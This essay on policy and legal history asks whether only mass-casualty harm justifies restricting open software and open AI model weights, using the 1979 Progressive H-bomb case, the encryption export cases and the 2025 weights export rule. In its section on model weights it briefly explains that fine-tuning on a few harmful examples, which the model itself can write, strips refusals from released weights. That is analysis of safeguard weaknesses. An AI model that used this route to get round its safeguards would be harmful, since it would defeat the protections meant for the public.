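# Mass-casualty harm as the threshold for restricting open-source software

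## The claim that only mass-casualty harm can justify restricting open software

Open-source software is software whose source code anyone may use, study, change and share, for any purpose. Programmers have published code on these terms for decades, and much of the internet runs on it. Scientists have a similar custom of publishing their methods and results. In the 2020s several AI companies began to release open-weight models, whose trained parameters (the weights) anyone can download, run and modify. Governments, scientific bodies and companies have sometimes tried to withhold some of this material, arguing that somebody would use it to hurt people.

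Many people who value openness say that only a catastrophe could justify restricting open software, and they usually have a pandemic in mind. Some critics of AI regulation also claim that people who already wanted to restrict open models turned to biology because it was the only field that could produce a large enough disaster.

### The argument in steps

Laid out in full, the reasoning goes like this:

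1. Openness in software, science and speech has very high value.
2. Ordinary misuse, such as fraud, piracy or small-scale violence, does too little harm to outweigh that value.
3. Only mass death could outweigh it.
4. Biology offers the clearest route from published information to mass death, because a contagious agent can kill people far from the place where someone released it.
5. The case for restricting open software therefore comes to rest on biology.

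This strict form of the argument is a reconstruction. The people who come closest to it hold parts of it, mostly in softer versions. *Propaganda or Science* (2023), by the pseudonymous writer 1a3orn, criticizes the evidence that open language models would help terrorists build biological weapons. A reply in the discussion under the essay, apparently by 1a3orn, grants that if future open models added greatly to the danger of a covid-like pandemic, that would be "a component in a good argument for banning them", which is weaker than calling it a sufficient reason. 1a3orn also weighs benefits against harms, and suggests that faster cures for cancer could be worth even a hundred attacks like the anthrax letters of 2001. A member of the biosecurity group SecureBio, who co-wrote one of the criticized papers, answered that the comparison should be with agents that can start a pandemic from a single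 release. The two disagreed about the evidence, but both treated pandemic-scale harm (deaths in the millions from an agent that spreads from person to person) as the harm worth arguing about.

Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, accepts the premise about biology. In January 2026, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quoted him calling biology "by far the area I'm most worried about", because of its potential for destruction and the difficulty of defence. He also accepts much of the premise about value. In Anthropic's July 2026 statement on open weights, he described open models without dangerous capabilities as "a public good". Yet he asked for mandatory safety tests of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, rather than a ban, and he wanted the tests to cover cyberattacks and the models' own alignment as well as biology.

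One could also argue that even a catastrophic risk might not justify restrictions. *Thoughts on governing catastrophic AI misuse risk*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, considers the view that society should accept some risk of misuse to avoid concentrating control over AI. It grants that this may be "a very valid argument" but predicts that national-security officials would find it hard to take seriously.

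The higher supporters set the threshold for mass-casualty harm, the more their argument depends on biology. A mass-casualty harm is one event that kills or seriously injures many people, and US state laws on AI put the number as low as about 50. At that threshold, a chemical attack would qualify, and a cyberattack on a hospital or power grid might. According to the Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, AI developers and government testing institutes now treat a major AI-assisted cyber, biological or chemical attack as a credible concern. At a threshold of a million deaths, far fewer kinds of event would qualify, and a pandemic is the obvious one.

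### The rules behind the three values

Openness means somewhat different things in software, science and speech. In software, people often defend it by pointing to the useful things it has produced. In a July 2026 open letter quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2026), technology companies credited the tradition of building on existing work with driving innovation since the open-source movement began.

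*The Open Source Definition (Annotated)* (2006), from the Open Source Initiative, lists ten conditions for a licence to count as open source. Under the sixth, a licence must not restrict anyone from using the program in a particular field of endeavour, such as business or genetic research. The genetic research example supports only limited conclusions, because the Initiative's stated reason for the rule is commercial. It wanted to stop licence terms that kept companies from using open-source programs.

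The rule has no exception for severe harm, so a licence that allowed every use except weapons development would break it. But the rule binds only people who want to call their licences open source, and a government can still restrict the software by law. The Initiative explains in a note on export controls that a licence may remind users of export law but may not build the restrictions into its own terms.

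Most downloadable AI models do not meet the definition of open source. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that developers usually publish the weights without the training code or data. Meta's Llama models also carry restrictive licence conditions.

For science, the main American text is National Security Decision Directive 189, which President Reagan issued in September 1985 amid concern that the Soviet bloc was acquiring Western technology for military use. A National Academy of Sciences study had concluded that universities and open publication contributed little to this transfer. The White House directive, *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (1985), defines fundamental research as basic and applied research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share broadly, as distinct from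 proprietary research, industrial development and production. The policy was that "to the maximum extent possible, the products of fundamental research remain unrestricted".

When national security required control over federally funded work, agencies were to classify it, and to decide before awarding a grant whether classification was needed. They could not otherwise restrict unclassified fundamental research unless a statute provided for it. *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, a critical paper from the time, describes a loophole that let the administration seek control again.

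The directive has nevertheless lasted. As national security adviser, Rice confirmed that it would stay in effect (*Condoleezza Rice Letter on NSDD 189*, 2001), and the Federation of American Scientists reported on a later Defense Department memo that reaffirmed it. Stanford University's guidance for its researchers, *Fundamental Research* (2021, updated May 2025), still relies on the directive's definition.

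A prior restraint is a government order or licensing rule that blocks speech before it is published. US courts presume that prior restraints are unconstitutional and put a heavy burden on the government to justify one. Courts apply strict scrutiny to most laws that single out speech for its content, which means the government must show that the restriction is narrowly drawn to serve a compelling interest. Under these doctrines, courts consider the gravity of a harm, its likelihood and whether milder measures are available.

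None of these rules contains a number of deaths. The idea of a fixed bar has to come from somewhere else.

### A fixed threshold compared with weighing

The severity of a harm is its size if it happens. A severity threshold is a level of severity below which, on this view, no other consideration can justify restricting openness. Someone who instead weighs cases by expected harm, which is the probability of a harm multiplied by its size, will often disagree with someone who applies a threshold.

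Two hypothetical programs can have the same expected harm but fall on opposite sides of a mass-casualty threshold. Program A creates a 0.1% chance each year of an event that kills 1 million people. Program B is certain to lead to 1,000 deaths every year. The expected harm of Program A is 0.001 × 1,000,000, or 1,000 deaths a year, the same as for Program B. If the threshold is 100,000 deaths in one event, a government may restrict Program A but may never restrict Program B. After ten years, Program B will have led to 10,000 deaths, while there is a 99% chance that Program A will have led to none.

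A threshold based on severity alone also covers extremely improbable harms. A one-in-a-billion yearly chance of a million deaths would meet this threshold, even though its expected harm is one thousandth of a death a year. A sensible threshold therefore needs a condition on probability as well.

Even so, there are decent reasons to want a threshold. Officials can allege some small harm from almost any publication, and a high bar keeps them from acting on each allegation. Small harms often have other remedies, such as prosecuting the person who did the damage. The benefits of openness are spread over many people and hard to count, so weighing each case separately may undercount them. And a pandemic could overwhelm hospitals and governments in a way that the same number of deaths over a thousand years would not, so there is reason to treat it as worse than its expected harm suggests.

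A mass-casualty threshold depends on the probabilities of very rare events, which are the hardest to estimate. If only a catastrophe can justify a restriction, anyone who wants to restrict software has an incentive to find a catastrophic risk, and opponents will struggle to show that the estimate is wrong. A strict threshold would therefore encourage the behaviour that critics allege in the case of biology.

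Anyone who weighs the harms of open release also has to count the benefits that a restriction would remove. For AI, Greenblatt's *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released* weighs the harm from misuse against the help that open models give safety researchers outside the big companies, and against the public awareness of AI's capabilities that open release creates.

Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) try to combine the approaches in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a document by the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI. They keep "red lines" for unacceptable outcomes, and they estimate likelihood and severity by looking at where people will run a model, who might misuse it, what it can do and how well society could absorb the damage. On their account, the same model can be acceptable in a well-prepared society but unacceptable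 in a poorly prepared one. They also note that nobody has yet worked out risk thresholds specific to open-weight models.

### How marginal risk changes the sums

In the example so far, each program is held responsible for every death that follows its use, though much of that harm might have happened anyway. Marginal risk is the risk that a release adds beyond what existing models, books and the internet already allow. 1a3orn argues that there is little use in stopping a language model from explaining how to make gunpowder when an encyclopedia will do. Researchers who try to measure marginal risk look for uplift, which is how much a tool improves a person's chance of completing a harmful task compared with their chance without it.

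Suppose that without Program A there would still be a 0.09% yearly chance of the same million deaths, because other tools are nearly as good. Releasing it raises the chance to 0.1%, so its marginal harm is 0.01 percentage points of risk, or 100 expected deaths a year. If nobody would have died without Program B, its marginal harm is still 1,000 deaths a year, ten times as much, although only Program A meets the threshold.

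Assessing each release by its marginal risk can understate the total risk. Ten successive releases that each add 0.01 percentage points of risk together add 0.1 points, or 1,000 expected deaths a year, even though each release looked minor when its developer assessed it. Bengio and colleagues warn about this accumulation, and Tse and colleagues want developers to review the running total periodically.

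How much risk an open release adds also depends on the baseline. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) cites an estimate by the UK's AI Security Institute that leading open-weight models are only four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber capabilities. An open release can still add risk when a closed model has the same capabilities, because the closed model has guardrails and a company watching how people use it. The fair comparison is with what the closed model will actually do for someone planning an attack.

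### Why model weights are a special case

A company can release a closed model later, but nobody can recall model weights after release. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face can delete their copies, which deters casual users, but a determined person can find the files elsewhere. The developer also cannot make everyone install a corrected version.

The inability to recall released weights does not distinguish them from source code or scientific papers, which cannot be recalled either. The difference has more to do with safeguards. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, and for a closed model they can also add filters and suspend accounts. Once the weights are public, developers can no longer enforce filters or suspensions, and users can remove the refusals by fine-tuning, which means training the model a little further on new examples. According to Tse and colleagues, a small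 number of harmful examples is enough, and an attacker can get the model itself to write them. One skilled group can then publish the altered model for people who lack the skill to alter it themselves.

Some things limit the danger. The largest models need expensive hardware to run and modify. Developers can also filter hazardous material out of the training data. Bengio and colleagues report that this can be ten times as effective against harmful fine-tuning as defences added after training, though it may weaken some useful abilities. A user can still supply the missing information in a document. Companies can also release models in stages. Z.AI had outside security partners test GLM-5.3 first, and released the weights only after the safety evaluations.

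Timing is a problem for the threshold argument because a developer must decide before release, when it knows only roughly what other people will be able to do with the model. If everyone waits for proof of mass-casualty harm, the proof will come too late to withhold that model. The same timing problem can also push governments to overreact. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma observe in *Untangling AI Openness* that earlier restrictions applied to narrow kinds of code, such as strong encryption and DVD-decryption tools, and that open-source software as a whole was never close to being illegal. With AI, they argue, treating models as simply "open" or "closed" has made outright prohibition a real possibility.

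### What to ask of each case

People often confuse different disputes about the threshold, including whether only mass-casualty harms have led to restrictions and whether only such harms should. The historical record cannot settle the second question, because a government might restrict software for trivial reasons and be wrong every time.

The third dispute is over the selection claim, which holds that advocates of restriction chose biology because they needed a catastrophic reason, not because evidence led them there. Biology is prominent in AI policy. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin et al., 2024) describes biological tests at the US and UK AI safety institutes, and a US executive order that set a lower computing threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences. That prominence fits the selection claim, but it also fits the simpler explanation that officials found biology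 frightening. The Congressional Research Service (2003) had already recorded growing concern about open publication after the attacks of 2001 and after researchers showed that they could create poliovirus artificially. This history makes it unlikely that advocates of AI restrictions invented the worry, though it doesn't show why any particular advocate took it up. Even advocates with bad motives may be right about the danger.

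The same questions therefore apply to each case from 1979 to 2026. What harm did people allege, and how many deaths, if any, would it have caused? How likely was it, and how much of the risk came from the publication in dispute? Did a court order, a licensing rule or the publisher's own decision lead to a restriction? Did the severity of the harm decide the outcome, or did something else, such as a property right, weak evidence or the material already being in circulation?

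## The hydrogen bomb article, 1979

In March 1979 a US federal judge ordered *The Progressive*, a small political monthly in Madison, Wisconsin, not to print an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The order is the clearest case in American law of a court restricting speech for fear of mass death. Howard Morland, a freelance writer without a security clearance, had pieced the article together from published material, interviews and visits to weapons plants. He and his editors wanted to show that official secrecy about the bomb was ineffective and kept the public out of the debate.

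According to the judge in *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (Warren, 1979), the Department of Energy received a copy of the article from the magazine on 27 February, with a request to check its technical accuracy. Officials replied that parts of it were secret and offered to help rewrite them. On 7 March the magazine's lawyer told them it would publish unless a court intervened, and the government sued the next day.

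### The tests Warren had to apply

An order of this kind is a prior restraint, and Warren had two Supreme Court decisions to guide him. In *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), the justices struck down a state law that a court had used to shut down a Minneapolis newspaper after it accused the police chief and other officials of tolerating gangsters. Chief Justice Hughes's opinion set limits on the protection against prior restraint. In wartime, he wrote, nobody would question a government's power to stop publication of the sailing dates of troop transports or the number and location of troops. He also made exceptions for obscenity and incitement to violence.

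The troopship exception does depend on deaths, but a transport might carry only a few thousand soldiers. The example is persuasive because little has to happen between the publication and the deaths, since an enemy who knows when a ship sails can wait for it. The Court also made an exception for obscenity, which kills nobody, so even in 1931 it was not reserving prior restraint for mass-casualty harm.

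In 1971 the U.S. government tried to stop two newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of American decisions on Vietnam. The Supreme Court refused to block publication, by six votes to three, in *New York Times Co. v. United States*. In a short unsigned opinion, the majority held only that the government had not met its heavy burden. The justices gave their reasons in separate opinions, which differed a good deal.

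Justices Black and Douglas would have allowed no injunctions against the news. Justice Stewart thought some of the documents should stay secret, but he could not say that disclosure would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country or its people. Justice Brennan objected that the government's case rested on "could", "might" and "may". He wanted stricter proof that publication would "inevitably, directly, and immediately" cause something comparable to "imperiling the safety of a transport already at sea".

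Brennan also supposed, for the sake of argument, that modern weapons might justify suppressing information that "would set in motion a nuclear holocaust", even in peacetime. Nobody had alleged that a history of the Vietnam War would do so. Alexander Bickel, who argued the case for the *New York Times*, had said he would draw the line at the hydrogen bomb. Morland had therefore picked the one subject on which even defenders of the press were prepared to accept restrictions. But under Brennan's wording, the government still had to show that the article would lead to nuclear war, not just that it could.

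Justice White, who joined Stewart, emphasized instead that Congress had passed no law authorizing an injunction against the newspapers. He noted in passing that a court may stop a newspaper from printing someone else's copyrighted work, another prior restraint unrelated to any risk of death.

### Data that is secret from the start

In 1979 the government had the statute it had lacked in 1971. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 gives special protection to "Restricted Data", which covers all data on designing, manufacturing or using atomic weapons, producing nuclear material, and using that material to generate energy. Quist explains in *Security Classification of Information* that such data is "born classified". No official has to stamp it secret, and a private person who produces it without seeing any government document could break the law by telling a colleague.

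The Act forbids people to disclose this data if they have reason to believe that it will be used to injure the United States or to give a foreign nation an advantage. Under the U.S. Code's *The Public Health and Welfare* title, the Attorney General can ask a court for an injunction against anyone who is about to violate the Act. Congress acted because of the atomic bomb's destructive power, but it restricted data by subject, and an expected advantage to a foreign nation is enough for a violation even if no one would die.

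The government rarely needed a court to enforce these rules. In 1950, as Quist recounts, the Atomic Energy Commission asked *Scientific American* to cut parts of the physicist Hans Bethe's article on the hydrogen bomb. The magazine deleted several sentences and destroyed 3,000 copies it had already printed. *The Progressive* refused a similar request.

### Warren's comparison of the two mistakes

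Warren did not think the article was a recipe, because a country needs heavy industry and teams of skilled scientists to make the weapon. As he put it, "One does not build a hydrogen bomb in the basement." But he feared that the article "could possibly" help a medium-sized country build one sooner by steering it away from dead ends. He thought delay mattered even if other countries would get the bomb eventually, and pointed out that Hitler's V-1 and V-2 weapons had come too late to affect the outcome of the Second World War.

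The officials who gave evidence for the government described the harm in similar terms. The Secretary of Defense expected a substantial increase in the risk that thermonuclear weapons would spread, followed by threats or use. Neither he nor the Secretary of State gave a probability for any of this in the statements Warren quoted.

Warren then compared the mistakes he could make and found what he called a "disparity of risk". If he wrongly stopped the article, he would seriously infringe the freedom of the press, with what he believed was the first order of its kind in American history, but another judge could reverse the order later. Wrongly allowing the article "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all", which would be irreversible.

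| | If publication would lead to catastrophe | If publication would be harmless |
|---|---|---|
| **Stop the article** | Catastrophe avoided | Press wrongly censored, but a court can lift the order |
| **Allow the article** | Mass death, which nobody can reverse | Nothing lost |

Warren used no numbers, but the reasoning is easy to write as a formula. Let *p* be the probability that publication would cause the catastrophe and that an order would prevent it. Let *H* be the harm of the catastrophe and *C* the cost of wrongly censoring the magazine. Allowing the article has an expected cost of *p* × *H*, and stopping it has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *C*. Stopping it is better whenever

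*p* > *C* / (*C* + *H*).

Suppose wrongful censorship is as bad as 1,000 deaths, which is a high estimate for a few pages in a magazine. If the feared event would also kill 1,000 people, the judge should issue the order only if *p* is above 50%. The threshold falls to about 0.1% for an event that would kill a million people, and to about one in 4 million for one that would kill 4 billion, most of the world's population in 1979.

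When the harm is large enough, therefore, almost any probability meets the bar. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the article helps some country get the bomb sooner, a 1% chance that this causes a war, and a 1% chance that the war kills nearly everyone. The combined probability is one in 100,000, which is still forty times the bar. A judge could use the same calculation to suppress a physics textbook.

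The table also omits the possible risks of censorship. Erwin Knoll, the magazine's editor, told the court that publication would make the country safer because its security depended on open and informed debate. If he was even slightly right, censorship could also raise the risk of nuclear war, and the bottom left cell would no longer be the only one with mass death in it. Warren answered that the public did not need technical details to debate nuclear policy. That is reasonable, but it is a judgement about probabilities, and the size of the catastrophe is not evidence for it.

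Brennan's test would have ruled out this sort of reasoning. He required harm that was inevitable, direct and immediate, which set a minimum probability however severe the harm might be. Warren did not openly reject that approach. He formally found that publication "will result in" direct, immediate and irreparable damage, because it would speed up other countries' weapons programmes. But a few lines earlier he had found only that the article "could materially reduce" the time certain countries needed to develop weapons. His legal conclusions also relied on the "likelihood" of injury, whereas Stewart had required damage that would surely follow. The order is therefore hard to reconcile with Stewart's opinion, and even harder to reconcile with Brennan's.

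Warren had other grounds besides severity. He described the Atomic Energy Act as the most vital difference from the Pentagon Papers case, though he concluded that he could have issued the order without it. The order also seemed to him a small restriction, since the government wanted to remove only certain technical passages from the article. The ruling does not show whether he would have stopped the whole article, or whether a higher court would have accepted an order that rested on severity alone.

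### An offer of mediation

Before he issued the order, Warren proposed to the two sides that five mediators, including weapons scientists and people from the media, try to agree on what to delete. He took the idea of a settlement from a brief by the Federation of American Scientists, which had urged the magazine to consider the damage the article could do to both nonproliferation efforts and press freedom. Earl Munson, the magazine's main lawyer, told the court that the editors would not bargain over their First Amendment rights, according to The Press' *Judge, in landmark decision, bars article on H-bomb* (1979).

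The scientists' brief is also somewhat relevant to the selection claim. According to Warren's summary, the Federation expected similar disputes over other technologies, such as recombinant DNA, the technique of combining genetic material from different sources. It thought research on this technique might someday reveal means of destruction that nobody ought to publish. This was more than twenty years before the anthrax letters, and long before anyone could download a language model. Scientists considering which publications might kill a great many people had therefore already identified biology as the next candidate after nuclear weapons, though a single hypothetical example cannot explain why particular people later chose to argue from biology.

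### The defence that the facts were already public

The magazine mainly replied that the article contained nothing secret. Its lawyers argued that anyone diligent could find the same facts, and that other countries already had them or could get them. If so, the article would add no marginal risk, and the order would prevent no harm, however terrible the weapon was.

The government answered that a collection of public facts can be more dangerous than the facts separately. Bethe, whose article the Atomic Energy Commission had cut in 1950, gave sworn evidence for the government that the public literature did not contain the design ideas in Morland's text. Warren agreed that some of the text was new, and he gave weight to the skill Morland had needed to ask the right questions and to tell relevant facts from irrelevant ones. The government's argument has some merit, because a good summary can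 save a reader months. But Morland had studied little science at university, which suggests that a government with trained physicists could have done the same work without him.

In the spring the defence found stronger evidence. Dmitri Rotow, a researcher for the American Civil Liberties Union, discovered that the government had mistakenly declassified two weapons reports and left them in the public section of the library at the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory. In a June 1979 recording (MPR, 1979), Knoll said that one of them had been on the open shelves for at least three years, and that a competent scientist who had read it would learn nothing significant from Morland's article. The government agreed in court that this report revealed what it had called the essential secret of the bomb.

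On 15 June Warren nevertheless refused to lift the order. He ruled that a mistaken declassification had not put the reports in the public domain in the legal sense, and that recent press articles on the subject were too vague and speculative to have put the information there. He wrote that whether foreign scientists or spies had seen the reports was "a matter of conjecture" and that he could not decide it.

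Warren's reasoning is weakest on whether the secret was already out. If he could not tell, he could not know whether his order protected anything. Brennan had said a court may not restrain the press on the basis of conjecture, and the government carried the burden of proof. Warren still resolved the doubt in the government's favour, consistent with the disparity of risk.

### How the case ended

The magazine appealed, but the order stayed in force through the summer. An appeals judge partly refused the magazine's request for a faster hearing, which was then due on 10 September (U.S. Supreme Court, 1979). On appeal, the government went further, arguing that the First Amendment did not protect technical data at all, a claim related to the later dispute over whether computer code is speech.

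Meanwhile Chuck Hansen, a computer programmer in California who collected information about nuclear weapons as a hobby, had worked out his own design from public sources without seeing Morland's article. He described his conclusions in a letter to a senator and sent copies to several newspapers. The government obtained an order barring a student paper in Berkeley from printing the letter, but the *Madison Press Connection* printed it on 16 September. The government then dropped its case against *The Progressive*.

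The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit dismissed the appeal on 1 October 1979 (*United States v. Progressive, Inc*). *The Progressive* printed Morland's article in its November issue, and the Justice Department later announced that it would not prosecute. Parker (2009), in *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.) (1979)*, writes that Warren's opinion still serves as a precedent in disputes over classified information. Other judges may find the opinion persuasive, but a trial judge's decision does not bind them, and no appeals court ever ruled on whether Warren was right.

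The government may have had more than one reason to withdraw. Withdrawing avoided the risk of losing on appeal, which could have permanently weakened the Atomic Energy Act. Quist gives the simpler explanation that essentially the same information had appeared elsewhere, and the timing supports him. The potential harm was as severe in September as it had been in March, when that severity, with the help of a statute, was enough to win the government a temporary order. But the order lost its purpose once a Madison newspaper published much the same material, which brought *p* in the formula close to zero.

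## Encryption code in the 1990s and export rules for AI model weights

In the 1990s the US State Department classed encryption software as a munition, so Americans needed a licence under arms-export rules to send it abroad. Such software scrambles messages so that only someone with the right key can read them. Governments and armies had dominated cryptography for most of its history, but by then university researchers were publishing on it and ordinary people needed it for email and card payments. The hydrogen bomb case had left open whether the First Amendment protects technical data, and two appeals courts faced a similar question about the encryption rules.

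### The harm officials feared

Officials worried mostly about losing intelligence. William Lowell of the State Department said in a written declaration that the spread of encryption would help foreign targets hide "information vital to national security interests". He pointed to foreign militaries, which had long encrypted their messages, and to terrorists and drug smugglers, who could do the same. The Ninth Circuit quotes him at length in *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999), the best-known ruling on the export rules. President Clinton added in his *Memorandum on Encryption Export Policy* (1996) that encryption in the hands of international criminal organisations "can threaten the safety of U.S. citizens here and abroad".

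Some of these harms could involve deaths, even a great many if encryption hid a message that would have warned of a large attack. But encryption does not kill anyone directly, and a published program could lead to a massacre only if the attackers chose it over other ways of hiding their messages, American agencies could otherwise have read those messages, and someone would have acted on the warning in time. Lowell and Clinton described a gradual loss of the government's ability to listen, spread over many messages and years. Neither tied the rules to a single mass-casualty event or estimated how many people might die.

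Clinton also resisted any test of marginal risk. In *Executive Order 13026* (1996), signed on the same day as the memorandum, he declared that exports could do harm "even where comparable products are or appear to be available" from foreign sources. He suspended the parts of export law that dealt with foreign availability and let the Commerce Secretary decide whether to consider it. He added that the facts about foreign availability could not be disclosed to the public or reviewed in court without exposing classified information. His claim about harm has some merit, since many people use whatever program is easiest to get, and wider distribution can matter even when alternatives exist. But under the order, an exporter who could prove that foreigners already sold the same product had no right to a licence on that ground.

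### Bernstein's four pages of code

Daniel Bernstein developed an encryption method called Snuffle while he was a doctoral student at Berkeley. He meant it partly as a political argument. The arms rules covered encryption but not one-way hash functions, which are formulas whose input nobody can work out from the output. Bernstein thought the distinction was absurd, and Snuffle showed how to build an encryption system around a hash function.

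Bernstein wanted to publish a mathematical paper, the source code (less than four printed pages) and a set of instructions in English. The State Department told him he needed a licence for all three. He sued in February 1995, and in June the department told him the rules did not cover the paper after all. Others had similar trouble. According to statements Bernstein gave the court, Philip Zimmermann had faced a criminal investigation for publishing encryption software on the internet.

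The trial judge, Marilyn Patel, ruled in April 1996 that source code was speech, and in December she ruled that the arms rules were an unconstitutional prior restraint. By then Clinton had moved civilian encryption to the Commerce Department's export rules. Bernstein challenged those rules too and won again in August 1997, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*.

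Under the Commerce rules, officials decided case by case whether an export was "consistent with U.S. national security and foreign policy interests". They had 90 days to decide or to refer the application to the President, who had no deadline. A rejected applicant could appeal within the department but not to a court. Posting code on the internet counted as exporting it unless the author took precautions against downloads from abroad, but a printed book of the same code generally needed no licence. A foreign intelligence service could have typed in Bernstein's four pages in an afternoon, so the rule seems to have protected little in his case.

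In May 1999 the Ninth Circuit ruled 2–1 for Bernstein. Judge Betty Fletcher reasoned that cryptographers use source code to express ideas precisely, much as mathematicians use equations. The government had argued that code differs from a recipe or a blueprint because it can control a computer directly. Fletcher answered that a computer cannot run source code until another program translates it into object code, the ones and zeros that the machine executes. Snuffle suited this argument because Bernstein had left out the hash function, and his code could not encrypt anything until somebody added one. Fletcher also wrote that source code's practical use does not cancel the protection for what it expresses, but she gave no opinion on object code.

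The rules failed because they gave officials unlimited discretion, with no firm deadlines and no review by a judge. The size of the harm did not affect the ruling. In a footnote, Fletcher cited the tests from the Pentagon Papers case and noted that the government did not claim to meet them. A licensing scheme with clear criteria, short deadlines and access to a court might have survived her reasoning, even if it prevented no greater harm.

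Fletcher also considered the harm to people who didn't write code. She thought that because email was so easy to intercept, secure encryption might help them recover some of the privacy they had lost. A restriction meant to protect Americans could therefore leave them less safe in other ways.

Judge Thomas Nelson dissented, arguing that exporting encryption code is more like conduct than speech because most people want the code to encrypt things and few can read it. He would have let Bernstein argue that the rules violated his own rights as an academic, but would not have struck the rules down for everyone. Judge Myron Bright, who voted with Fletcher, acknowledged that Nelson had a valid point about the code's function.

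The ruling lasted less than five months. On 30 September 1999 a majority of the Ninth Circuit's active judges voted to have a larger panel rehear the case, and the court withdrew Fletcher's opinion in a short order, *Bernstein v. United States Department Of Justice* (1999). The government relaxed the rules before the larger panel could meet, and in April 2000 the court sent the case back to Patel. Bernstein told her that the new rules were still too burdensome.

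At a hearing in October 2002, the Justice Department's lawyer promised that the government would not enforce several parts of the new rules. According to *The Bernstein Cryptography Case Is Dismissed* (2003), he said the regulators did not want collaborating researchers to email them "every time they change something in an algorithm". Patel relied on these promises and ended the case in 2003 without deciding whether the rules were constitutional. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein calls the outcome a settlement in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (2024). The Clearinghouse's case history instead records a judgment for the government, on the ground that Bernstein lacked standing to sue. Rozenshtein is right, though, that Fletcher's opinion has no legal force but that other courts have cited it widely.

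### Junger's website

Peter Junger, who taught computer law at Case Western Reserve University in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on his website to show how computers work. He also worried that the export rules might stop him from accepting foreign students into his class, according to the ACLU of Ohio's *Junger v. Daley*.

In June 1997 Junger asked the Commerce Department how it would classify his material. Officials replied that the licensing rules covered four of his five programs. He could export the first chapter of his textbook on paper, code included, but an electronic copy would need a licence if it contained controlled software. He never applied for a licence and instead challenged the rules in court. In 1998 a trial judge ruled against him, finding that encryption code was too functional to count as protected speech.

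The Sixth Circuit reversed that decision in *Junger v. Daley* in April 2000. Chief Judge Boyce Martin compared source code to a musical score, which most people cannot read but musicians use to communicate. He thought the code's practical function mattered later, when a court considers the government's reasons for regulating it. For that stage he looked to intermediate scrutiny, which is less demanding than strict scrutiny. It requires the government to show that a rule serves an important or substantial interest, that the harms are "real, not merely conjectural", and that the rule will relieve them directly and materially.

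Martin accepted that national security can outweigh free speech. He found the evidence so far inconclusive on whether it did in this case, and he sent the case back for the trial judge to consider under the relaxed rules. Under his test, the government needs good evidence of harm, but the harm need not be very large. In the hydrogen bomb case, Warren had accepted weaker evidence because the possible harm was so large.

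### Why the government relaxed the rules

Clinton took civilian encryption off the munitions list in 1996 but kept the licence requirement. His reasons for the change included the growing use of encryption to protect privacy and the importance of the encryption market to the US economy.

The White House announced the larger change in September 1999, and the Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000) put it into effect the following January. Companies could now export encryption of any strength to private customers abroad, usually after a technical review. The bureau kept its restrictions on seven countries that the US listed as supporters of terrorism, including Iran and North Korea.

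The rules were looser for published source code. An author could post code without any review if anyone could use it without agreeing to pay a royalty on products made with it. The author only had to send the government a copy or the web address by the time of publication. The bureau said it wrote this exemption partly to take account of the "open source" approach to software development. Posting code where anyone could download it would not count as knowingly exporting it to a forbidden destination. In October 2000 the government extended the exemption to free object code made from such source code (Federal Register, 2000).

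The courts probably influenced the source code exemption, or at least its timing. The White House announced the new policy four months after Fletcher's ruling, and the bureau issued the exemption while the larger panel was still due to rehear the case. The exemption gave Bernstein much of what he had asked for and spared the government a second ruling that could have become binding precedent. On his website, cr.yp.to, he describes it as "a big exception" that the government added before the rehearing could happen.

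But the January rule also freed finished commercial products, and Fletcher had not addressed the object code in them. Trade concerns better explain that part of the rule. The bureau said the new policy would promote electronic commerce and give US companies new opportunities in the global market. Several companies had warned it that the European Union might let encryption products move freely among its members, and it promised to keep American exporters from falling behind. IBM, Microsoft, Sun Microsystems and Citigroup are all on the government's list of *Public Comments on Encryption Rule*.

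The availability of encryption abroad seems to have mattered mainly because it cost American companies sales. In 1996 Clinton accepted that comparable products might be on sale elsewhere, but he kept the export controls. By 2000 the prospect of European competitors selling more freely was a reason to loosen them. The causes can't be separated exactly, but commercial pressure probably did the most to loosen controls on products, while the lawsuits mostly affected the rules for published code.

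Officials lifted most of the restrictions without having to decide that the original harm was small. As late as 2002, the government defended the remaining rules as a way to learn what encryption it might encounter when collecting foreign intelligence. The loss of intelligence that Lowell feared would have grown if more people abroad used strong encryption.

### The 2025 rule on model weights

In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the Commerce Department applied export law to AI models. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) dealt largely with advanced computer chips, but it also placed a new control on the weights of "certain advanced closed-weight dual-use AI models". Dual-use products have both civilian and military uses. The rule exempted published weights because the department judged that the benefits of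 open-weight models currently outweighed their risks.

This reversed the approach of 1996, when the Clinton administration denied encryption software the usual exception for publicly available software, so programmers needed a licence to publish encryption code online. Under the 2025 rule, the controls did not apply to published models. A company might have needed a licence to send its weights privately to one foreign customer, but not to publish them.

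Controlling exports of closed model weights but not published ones makes more sense as a comparison of benefits and risks, though it looks perverse if the only aim is to keep powerful models from adversaries. A closed model that leaks to a foreign army may help nobody else, while a published one also helps researchers and businesses everywhere.

The word "currently" left room for a different answer later. In 2024, *Recommendations* from the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, another part of the Commerce Department, had advised the government to monitor open models and be ready to restrict future ones if "the risks of their wide availability sufficiently outweigh the benefits". Neither standard includes a minimum number of deaths. A mass-casualty risk could outweigh the benefits, but so could widespread fraud or hacking if the benefits were modest.

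The rule did not last long enough for anyone to find out. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it was withdrawing it. Its stated reasons were the burden on American companies and the damage to relations with other countries, and the danger of model weights was not the deciding issue.

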